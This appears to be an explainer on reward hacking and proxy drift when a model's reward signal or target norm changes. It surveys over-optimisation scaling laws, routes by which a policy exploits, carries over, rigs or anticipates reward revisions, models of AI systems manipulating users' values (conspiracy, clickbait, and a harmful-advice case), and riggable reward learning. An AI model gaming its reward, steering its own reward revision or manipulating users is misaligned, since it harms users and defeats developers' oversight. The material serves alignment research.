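# Reward hacking and proxy drift when a model is trained against a changing normative signal

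## Reward signals, over-optimisation and the ways a signal changes

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning model a high score in training without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It occurs in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each one, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Developers of chatbots and AI agents use these methods in the later stages of training, after the model has learned to predict text. Some tasks can be scored fairly reliably, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. No such test exists for good advice, so developers train the model against a stand-in built from human ratings, written criteria or another model's judgement. They later revise the stand-in because they have found faults in it or because their idea of good advice has changed.

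Most of what researchers have measured about reward hacking concerns a stand-in that stays put, so the fixed case comes first.

### The training loop

An assistant that answers everyday questions earns reward for helpful advice. A user might ask it whether to use a small inheritance to pay off a loan or to save it. The model that writes the reply is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this in the field's standard terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the action appends that token to the text. Everything in this description is known exactly except the reward, which developers have to construct from data.

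The *signal* is whatever produces the reward. In the running example it is a *reward model*, a second language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers show people two replies to the same question, record which one they prefer, and fit the reward model to thousands of these choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring reply, 1/(1 + e^−gap). If one reply scores 2 and the other scores 1, people should pick the first about 73% of the time; a gap of 3 corresponds to 95%. Human choices are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement among human annotators at 60 to 75%. Other signals use users' own ratings, a *rubric* (a list of written, weighted criteria that a judge model checks one by one),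 or some mixture.

Training repeats one cycle many times over. The policy writes a reply, the signal scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *KL divergence* measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from a reference model's. It averages, over the policy's own replies, the logarithm of how much more probable each reply has become. A reply that is now twenty times as probable as before contributes ln 20, or about 3 nats.

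The signal stands in for the *target norm*, the judgement developers care about, such as whether a response really was good advice for a particular person. A signal is *normative* when it is meant to express what is good or acceptable, and not only whether a task got done. Developers can't measure the target norm directly. Their best available estimate comes from a *gold judge*, a stronger evaluator that they keep out of training.

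### Over-optimisation against a fixed signal

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose the people who compared replies tended to prefer the longer one, because longer replies usually contained more information. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. This does no harm at first, because the policy's first replies contained too little information. Later, the replies about the inheritance grow to nine paragraphs, and the advice gets worse while the reward keeps rising. *Over-optimisation* is the stage in which the signal's score still rises while quality under the target norm falls.

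Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the amount of data they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of replies instead. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score separately.

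They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone: it drafts n replies and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from arithmetic, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so that 1,000 drafts amount to about 6 nats and 60,000 drafts to about 10. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, and found that these forms fitted the gold score R:

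- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The starting model scores zero by definition. The coefficient a sets how fast quality first improves, and b how quickly the improvement turns sour.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n form gives a gold score of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 at d = 2. The score peaks at 2.5 when d = a/(2b) = 5, which is a KL of 25 nats. It falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the assistant is exactly as good as it was before any optimisation. These coefficients are for illustration only. Reaching 25 nats by best-of-n would take about 200 billion drafts per question, whereas the largest run in the paper stopped near 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning form declines more gently. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), about 4.5, and returns to zero only around d = 12.

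None of this is visible on the proxy's own chart, where the score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. In this setup, a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the trade-off between gold score and KL. Perhaps surprisingly, a larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL. Giving the proxy more parameters or training it on more comparisons did help, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

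Gao and colleagues also related the coefficients to a 2018 taxonomy of four Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The *regressional* effect comes from noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in proxy score comes from the error. Such noise shrinks the gain but cannot reverse it, so the downward half of the curve needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues suggested the *extremal* effect, in which optimisation pushes replies outside the range the proxy was trained on, where the old correlations fail. The nine-paragraph reply is an example. The *causal* effect arises when a feature such as length is correlated with quality only because both have a common cause, so adding length does not improve quality. In the *adversarial* effect, the policy actively manipulates the proxy.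 Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for stronger ones.

The curve has held up reasonably well within its limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning form to methods that fit the policy directly to preference data without training a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the standard, the form had half the error of a simple quadratic in KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues could not determine. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget K and the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. They tested this with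 a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the law explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

Their upper bound on the gain is σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread of true quality among replies and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given question. If we guess that p = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7 for M = 300,000 comparisons, so optimisation beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise the bound and only adds risk. Ten times as many comparisons would increase the logarithm to 11 and raise the bound by only about 12%.

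All of these results depend on a fixed signal. The gold model stays frozen throughout, and each proxy stays frozen during the run that exploits it. Gao and colleagues sketched a formula for retraining the proxy in rounds, but it assumes that a and b stay constant. They also acknowledged that their setup could not capture the gap between the labels people give and what they intend.

Suppose the target norm shifts after the assistant has stopped at its peak, d = 5, so that the habits it acquired count against it more heavily and b doubles to 0.2. The peak moves to d = 2.5, and the assistant's score drops from 2.5 to 0 without further training, while the proxy's score stays the same. Defences that work against a frozen gold model may share this weakness. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and used the lowest of their scores, or penalised disagreement among them; in best-of-n sampling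 this removed over-optimisation altogether. But the five models differed only in their random seeds and were trained on identical comparisons. If people's views change, all five will go out of date together, and disagreement among their scores will not reveal the change.

### Three kinds of change

R1 is the signal currently in use, R2 is the signal that replaces it, and each is a *version*. Three different events can cause the change from R1 to R2.

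Developers may correct a faulty signal. For example, they may find that raters had been giving higher scores to any reply with a statistic in it, whether or not the statistic was real. R2 then measures the same idea of good advice more accurately than R1 did.

The target norm itself may also change. For example, the people responsible for the assistant used to want it to reassure anxious users about money, but after hearing from those users, they now want it to state the risks first. The old ratings accurately reflected the earlier norm.

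The model's own behaviour may also change the people or the data behind the signal. Users who have spent a year with brisk, confident answers may come to rate that style highly, and those who disliked it may have left and stopped giving ratings. New ratings then partly measure the model's influence, so in this case the newer data are suspect.

Continual learning is the study of models that learn from a changing stream of data. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) distinguish *virtual drift* from *real drift*. In virtual drift, new kinds of input arrive but every old verdict still holds, as when the assistant's users start asking about cryptocurrency. In real drift, the verdict on the same input changes, as when a reassuring reply about debt used to count as good and now counts as bad. Cossu and colleagues point out that researchers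 have used "virtual drift" in several incompatible senses, and the definition given here is the one they use.

Under virtual drift, developers can keep the old comparisons and add new ones. Under real drift, some old comparisons train the model on outdated verdicts, so forgetting them is desirable, at least in the region of inputs where verdicts changed, which the streaming literature calls the influence zone.

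Over-optimisation against a fixed signal is virtual drift caused by the policy itself, which moves into replies that no rater ever saw while the norm stays the same. Correcting a faulty signal looks exactly like real drift in the data, because the same reply gets a new label, but the norm has not changed. Telling the two apart requires knowing why the labels changed, which cannot be worked out from the labels alone. An assistant that influences its raters can produce the pattern of either virtual or real drift, depending on whether it has changed what people ask or how they judge.

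### What "proxy drift" means

People use "proxy drift" loosely, for a policy that wanders away from a frozen reward model's area of competence, for a reward model that has gone stale, or for values that have moved on. From here on it means a change over time in the mismatch between signal and target norm, whether the policy, the signal or the norm has moved. Imagine that someone could check 100 of the assistant's replies against both:

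| Moment | Signal approves | Target norm approves | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early training against R1 | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Later training against R1 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| R2 replaces R1, same policy | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Norm changes, same policy and R2 | 72 | 58 | 14 |

When R2 arrives, the score on the dashboard falls by 18 points, although the assistant is no worse than the day before. When the norm changes, twelve replies stop being acceptable, but the score doesn't change. Neither a drop in the score nor a steady score is therefore enough to show whether the assistant's replies are still acceptable.

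The net figures also understate the signal's errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining the "proxy gap" for each reply, as true value minus proxy reward. In these terms, *reward hacking* means scoring highly on the signal through behaviour that the target norm does not favour. Proxy drift can occur without reward hacking, as in the last row of the table, where the assistant's behaviour did not change.

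### Four routes of exploitation

A signal that changes gives a policy more ways to collect undeserved reward than a fixed one does.

1. The policy can exploit a version before its revision. It finds the bonus for quoting statistics in R1 and collects it for as long as R1 stays in force, and by the time R2 arrives the habit may be well established.

2. It can carry an exploit across a revision. R2 often inherits flaws from R1 because the same raters, data or base model stand behind both, and Wang and colleagues describe policies and evaluators that adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

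3. It can steer the revision. Developers build R2 partly from the policy's own replies and people's reactions to them, and a reward-learning process is *riggable* if its expected outcome depends on how the policy behaves.

4. It can act in anticipation of the revision, behaving under R1 with a view to what later training will reinforce. OpenAI reports, in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, that during reinforcement learning a model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models.

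Only anticipation requires the policy to represent its own training. Ordinary optimisation can produce the rest without the policy planning anything. An assistant that flatters its users gets better ratings, and if developers retrain the reward model on those ratings, the retrained model will reward flattery more.

### A public norm under revision

Companies seldom publish their reward signals, but some publish the norms those signals are supposed to serve. Since 2024, OpenAI has maintained a Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganised the document around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

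According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision explains existing principles more clearly, adds guidance on context, oversight and agency, adjusts some defaults, and retires much of the detailed style guidance. Clearer wording doesn't change the norm. The new guidance on how to use a person's past conversations covers a subject the old text treated only briefly, which is close to virtual drift. An adjusted default may be real drift, because the same reply could pass under one edition and fail under the other.

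One such candidate is hard to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the section on controlling and communicating side effects had moved from "root" level, which users cannot override, to "user" level, which they can override by explicit instruction. This changes the norm as written, but Mowshowitz also reports an assessment by Claude Opus, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, that the move makes no functional difference given what users could already do. Mowshowitz judges the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

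OpenAI has only partly explained how the October text bears on training. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, describes the Spec as a target to "train toward" and "evaluate against", and as an interface that deliberately leaves out the exact training recipe. An outsider therefore cannot infer from the new text whether any rewards changed, or which ones and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and reports that OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach the values.

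The March account describes a norm and a training process that move at different speeds. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to be zero to three months ahead of current model behaviour, and it acknowledges that training may lag behind updates to the Spec. When training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. There may be good reasons to change the Spec, for instance if the model's behaviour exposed a badly drafted rule, but doing so means that one model's behaviour can influence the standard that later models have to meet.

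The lag also affects measurement. Alongside the March account, OpenAI released a set of tests for compliance with the Spec, and its newer models do better on them than its older ones. OpenAI attributes most of this trend to real improvement and a small part to the older models being tested against policies newer than the models.

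## Choosing which version of people's values the model should serve

Diagnosing reward hacking requires first specifying whose judgement the target norm expresses. This is hard even with a single user, because people change their minds and the model may be the cause. For example, one user who has grown used to the financial assistant's brisk, confident answers now rates them highly, but a year ago she would have rated the same answers poorly. The assistant has hacked its reward if her earlier judgement counts, but has served her well if her present one does.

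### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a formal language. The usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), has one fixed reward function. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of external states, such as the conversation so far.
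- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

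T covers θ as well as s, so the system's actions can change the person. R_θ can also evaluate steps that occur while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a user can have a view today on how the assistant should treat her next year, even if she will disagree with that view by then.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy earns the highest total reward according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Developers then have to choose how to combine the conflicting evaluations. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once developers have chosen, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP by including the history in the state. Better optimisation therefore won't remove the difficulty of choosing.

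A claim that a system influenced someone needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, which does nothing at every step. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths their cognitive state might take, relative to inaction. If 10 in 100 users would come to prefer confident answers within a year even if the assistant did nothing, and 40 in 100 do when it acts, the assistant has influenced its users. A good maths tutor also influences pupils by this definition, so influence isn't necessarily bad. The definition doesn't require intent either. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences people, even as a side effect.

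### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one user, Bob, with two cognitive states. At each step the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values inaction at 10 per step and conspiracy content at −100, and he applies the same values to any future in which he has become a believer. As a conspiracy theorist, he values inaction at −100 and conspiracy content at 100. Over ten steps that begin with Bob in his natural state, the totals depend on who evaluates them:

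| Whose evaluation counts | Influence at every step | Inaction at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, throughout | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob, throughout | 1,000 | −1,000 |

The second row is the *real-time reward* objective. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to it when they count each click as reward as it happens. Influence gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, so its total over H steps is 100H − 200, against 10H for inaction. Inaction is better over two steps (20 against 0), but influence is better over three (100 against 30), and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. (A table in the paper's appendix lists influence as optimal at every horizon, which doesn't fit these payoffs.) Developers who watched only the reward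 would see one bad step and then high rewards that suggest a delighted user.

*Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a safety-trained language model to earn a thumbs-up from users. The reward rose, but the model occasionally behaved harmfully. The example is a user called Pedro, whose methamphetamine addiction was recorded in the system's memory. This is evidence that what a user approves of in the moment can be against the user's interests. It is weaker evidence about changing values, since Pedro was already addicted.

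Defenders of real-time reward might say that if Bob's numbers are right, he is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and that if natural Bob minded enough, his score would be lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that if natural Bob is allowed to raise his objection in proportion to the number of steps, the conspiracy-theorist Bob can raise his enthusiasm in response, and so on without end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other.

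Another of their examples casts more doubt on that assumption. A person originally values inaction at 5 per step and influence at 0. After being influenced, they value inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction. Ten steps of inaction earn 50, while nine steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Real-time reward therefore favours influence that both versions reject, only because the influenced version scores both actions higher.

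### Lock-in

A natural fix is the *initial reward* objective, which evaluates every step according to the person's cognitive state at the start. On one reading, learning a reward model once and then optimising against it amounts to this. This objective appears to remove any incentive to change the person, because the score no longer depends on what they come to think.

The repair works for natural Bob, and the system leaves him alone. But suppose developers collect his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. Ten steps of influence now score 1,000, and ten steps of inaction score −1,000. If Bob recovers by chance, the optimal policy is to push him back into conspiracy theories. This is *reward lock-in*, where a system holds a person to the preferences they had when the reward model was trained, including ones they might have had good reason to abandon.

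Periodic retraining may not release Bob, because developers would be asking for his evaluations while the policy is still influencing him. Suppose there are 100 users like Bob, each with a 5% chance at any step of being in his natural state despite the system's influence. If developers build R2 from the average of everyone's current evaluations, conspiracy content scores 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, and inaction scores −0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5. R2 therefore rewards the same behaviour as R1, and so will R3. In this toy case, switching the system off for one step before asking would return all 100 users to their natural state and reverse the result. Real people may take much longer to recover, or may not recover at all.

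Optimising initial reward can even push people away from the values it represents. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet even though the life would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial ambition motivates him to become one. He then hates it, rating it −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved. There is no limit to how badly the later Derek can fare, since the total excludes his own evaluations.

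### How many steps ahead the system optimises

The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards count in training. Some researchers have recommended short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others have found that longer ones removed it. Both can be right, because changing the horizon has three separate effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 steps to talk someone into a new political outlook, a system trained on 10-step episodes can't do this during training, and so can't learn that it is worthwhile.

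A longer horizon also leaves more time for influence to make up for the reward lost in achieving it, as it does with Bob from the third step. Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this to cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and no way back once the person has changed. If the long-run average reward per step achievable after the change exceeds the best long-run average without it by any fixed margin, then every optimal policy under real-time reward influences the person, provided the horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost in bringing about the change is a fixed amount, so its average per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, while the margin stays the same. For example, if changing a user loses 1,000 points and raises her average from 10 to 11, influence comes out ahead after about 1,000 steps. The same arithmetic applies to Bob, although the theorem doesn't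 strictly cover him because he recovers when the system stops.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can reveal the drawbacks of influence. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trusting user gives 5 points to ordinary news and 8 to clickbait. A disillusioned user gives 1 to ordinary news, which restores trust, and 0 to clickbait. With a one-step horizon, the system serves clickbait to every trusting user and ordinary news to every disillusioned one. It earns 8, 1, 8, 1 and so on, an average of 4.5, whereas serving only ordinary news would have averaged 5. With a two-step horizon, starting with news earns up to 5 + 8 = 13 and starting with clickbait earns at most 8 + 1 = 9, so the system starts with news. If it replans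 at each step, it never serves clickbait. If the episode has a fixed end, it serves clickbait on the last step.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They also warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might be long enough for a recommender to learn how to make users addicted. Whether recommenders in use today learn such strategies is an open empirical question.

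Developers may not know what horizon their system has, because retraining can give a system that looks short-sighted a much longer effective horizon. In 2016 YouTube chose whichever video had the highest predicted effect on watch time over the whole session. If developers repeatedly deploy such a system, collect the results and retrain the predictor, they are carrying out a standard procedure for improving a policy. With accurate enough predictions, this procedure converges on the policy that reinforcement learning over the whole session would have found.

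### Eight objectives compared

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues turned to the objective itself and compared eight candidates.

| Objective | What it optimises | Rationale | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person evaluates it at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step, as the person evaluates it at the end | Hindsight is better informed | Ignores all earlier views, so it favours influencing Bob even with one step |
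| Initial reward | Every step, as the person at the start would evaluate it | If changes in the person don't count, there is no reason to cause them | Lock-in, unlimited later misery, and influence away from the initial values |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the views the person would have held at that point under inaction | People can develop without lock-in | Gives up on helping people develop further, and still makes Derek a poet |
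| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's natural development unchanged | With influence ruled out, the present self is a fair judge | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current step only, by the person's current view | A system that ignores the future can't plan to exploit it | Clickbait, and weaker performance |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one chosen view | If one view is correct, it should decide | Somebody has to choose the view, and serving it can still lead people away from it |
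| ParetoUD | A policy that no version of the person ranks below inaction, and that cannot be improved for one version without costing another | No version of the person is worse off | Often permits only inaction |

Developers can choose among these objectives without noticing, by how they collect feedback. Summing a thumbs-up after every reply over a conversation is close to real-time reward, while using one rating at the end is close to final reward. Ordinary training on human comparisons resembles final reward if each token counts as a step, and myopic reward if each reply does. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions. A reward model trained on many people at many times blends their cognitive states in a way nobody designed.

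Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harmful influence on Bob, Derek and the clickbait reader. In all three cases they choose inaction, which for the clickbait reader means serving ordinary news. "UD" stands for *unambiguously desirable*, the requirement that every reachable version of the person rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. By natural Bob's values, each step of influence scores −100 instead of 10, so even one such step in a thousand violates the requirement, however highly the other version of Bob would rate it.

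ParetoUD can recommend action where all versions of a person agree on something. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor as a cook would prefer cooking and Taylor as a teacher would prefer teaching, but every version thinks that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits encouraging Taylor towards either career and rules out inaction. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise the rule because inaction always satisfies it. Inaction does always satisfy the no-harm half of the rule, but the efficiency half excludes it in cases like Taylor's. Their practical complaint still seems right, since agreement among all versions is probably rare when a system serves many purposes over a long time.

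A better ninth objective may not help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's case has the same numbers. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the payoffs and transitions can do both.

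### What makes influence legitimate

Carroll and colleagues suggest that AI assistants might still make acceptable trade-offs. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, in ways that everyone involved finds acceptable, without a theory of optimal help. Societies hold elections despite theorems showing that no voting rule has every desirable property. These comparisons are encouraging, but training tries out a vast number of ways of helping and keeps whichever earns the most approval, which a friend doesn't do. A standard that is good enough for a friend could fail under that much optimisation.

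Later proposals aim to define acceptable influence, and many start with whether people endorse it. On government "nudges", L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein held that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, and proposed requiring agreement both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's condition to whole policies. His condition would protect Bob but also leave Diana on the sofa. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses a more ambitious standard, under which people reach views that no further reflection would change. Follow-up surveys could check whether users feel they are meeting their considered goals. But a model that works from a crude guess at those goals could override the autonomy it was meant to protect.

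Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and propose five limits on it. A system should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper values. At the end, the person should endorse the course of events. The shift in their preferences should stay within a budget, relative to a baseline. Factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences should not grow. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

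The endorsement limit relies on the person's final state, so a thoroughly converted Bob would pass it, and the other limits have to rule out his conversion. The budget is promising but has problems as written. It adds up the distance between the person's expected preferences and the baseline at every step. Suppose a user's taste for risk is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a lesson she is glad to have had permanently moves it to 0.54. She then uses up 0.04 of the budget at every step, so a budget of 1 runs out after 25 steps. But a policy that is equally likely to push her taste for risk up or down by 0.3 leaves the expected value at 0.50 and uses up none of the budget.

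Developers also have to choose the baseline. For a financial assistant, no intervention could mean silence, a search engine or last year's model. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's lives already involve harm, such as addiction or discrimination.

Some researchers judge a change in values by how it came about instead of how large it was. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives working criteria for deciding whether a real conversation with a chatbot distorted someone's values. A change doesn't count as distortion if the user reflects on the model's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values, or if the change follows naturally from correcting a factual mistake. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that one has to know the mechanism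 behind a change before deciding whether to align a model to it. Legitimate changes should count, though that leaves open how heavily to weigh the older feedback. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) holds that philosophical dialogue in the Socratic tradition is so far the only general model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. That seems too strict, since people also change their minds legitimately through experience, as Diana does when she exercises.

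Evidence about how people's values changed can distinguish cases that payoffs can't. If the system converted Bob with false claims, it fails the factual test. Diana knows what is happening to her and has acquired no false beliefs. Ratings alone don't contain this information, so developers would need the conversations themselves and preferably the users' reasons. They would still depend partly on people's reports that their new values feel authentic, and a skilled manipulator could lead people to report the same thing.

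*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing the model's target instead. Some preferences change because of better information and reflection, and in those cases a model could aim at what the person would want if better informed. Others change through drift or the choice of a new way of life, which leaves the person no better informed. For those cases, the paper proposes aligning a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant, which respects a user's values and lets those values develop without manipulation. It notes that raters already do something like this when they judge whether a reply is helpful or truthful rather than whether they personally want it.

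Many users might welcome such restraint. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that trying to influence users was the most disliked trait, although only 18% of respondents opposed it. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias.

Under a role standard, the financial assistant's target norm is good advice, and a user's new taste for confident answers doesn't change what good advice is. This removes the most direct reward for shaping her taste. But whoever writes the standard must still say which ways of changing a user's values are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide this collectively. The people who decide, and the raters who apply the standard, may well be using AI assistants themselves.

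## Checking whether the model can steer the revision of its own reward

If the raters who supply data for R2 also use the assistant, its advice this month can affect how developers score it next month. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) devised a formal test for this kind of influence in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They studied agents that act on a reward function while still learning it, but the test also applies to a signal that developers revise between training runs.

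### The formal test

A *history* is the full record of what an agent did and observed. A *reward-learning process*, ρ, takes a history h and returns probabilities for different reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). A pipeline that collects a month of conversations and ratings and then fits R2 to them is one such process. The agent doesn't know exactly how the world will respond to its actions, so it has a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible environment.

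Every policy makes some histories more likely than others. If we average the reward functions learned from each history, weighted by how likely the policy makes that history, we get the reward function the agent can expect to end up with.

- The process is *unriggable* if this average is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards.
- It is *riggable* if the average depends on the policy.
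- It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone fixes the probability of each reward function, so that learning the reward just means finding out which environment the agent is in.

An uninfluenceable process satisfies P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summing over possible environments μ. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about the reward, but not the reward itself. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

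The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The reward function R_B rewards becoming a banker and R_D rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier route to reward, so the child can earn 10 under R_B but only 1 under R_D. Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what the parents are likely to say:

| What the parents would say | Expected reward function, asking the mother | Expected reward function, asking the father | Result |
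|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with even odds | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

If the parents are sure to disagree, the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask, and asking the mother is worth 10, while asking the other parent is worth 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one is worth 5.5, and the child learns a fact that was settled before the question was asked.

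Both choices are also worth 5.5 when the parents' answers are independent, but no prior fact determines which reward function is right. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother, R_B becomes certain, so R_B must be the right reward function in this environment. If the child asks the father, R_D becomes certain, so R_D must be the right one in the same environment. They can't both be right, so the right reward function depends partly on whom the child asks.

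### Why a stable average is not enough

An agent is about to play chess, with its side decided by a coin toss. It scores a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it scores a point if its opponent wins instead. With or without the switch, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win half its games against an equal opponent and could lose nearly all of them at will, the switch raises its expected score from about 0.5 to almost 1, so it flips the switch and plays to lose.

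An audit of the financial assistant could miss a similar reversal. Suppose half its users need a warning about risk and half need encouragement to invest. If the assistant led each group to reward the message the other group needs, everyone would get the wrong advice, but R2's average reward for warnings would be unchanged.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart may need odd reward functions. If the parents' answers are independent, for example, an environment in which both would say "banker" gets the reward function 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, which penalises success as a doctor. Optimal behaviour is the same under both processes, so this equivalence would not stop the chess agent from flipping the switch.

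Worse, an agent with a riggable learning process can *sacrifice reward with certainty*, meaning that it chooses a policy guaranteed to do worse than some alternative according to every reward function it might learn. Suppose the parents are sure to disagree, and asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under either career. Asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child still asks her. Yet R_B would give 10 for asking the father and only 9 for asking the mother, while R_D would give 1 and 0, so asking the father scores higher under both functions. The child asks the mother because her answer makes R_B the reward function, and R_B gives higher rewards than R_D.

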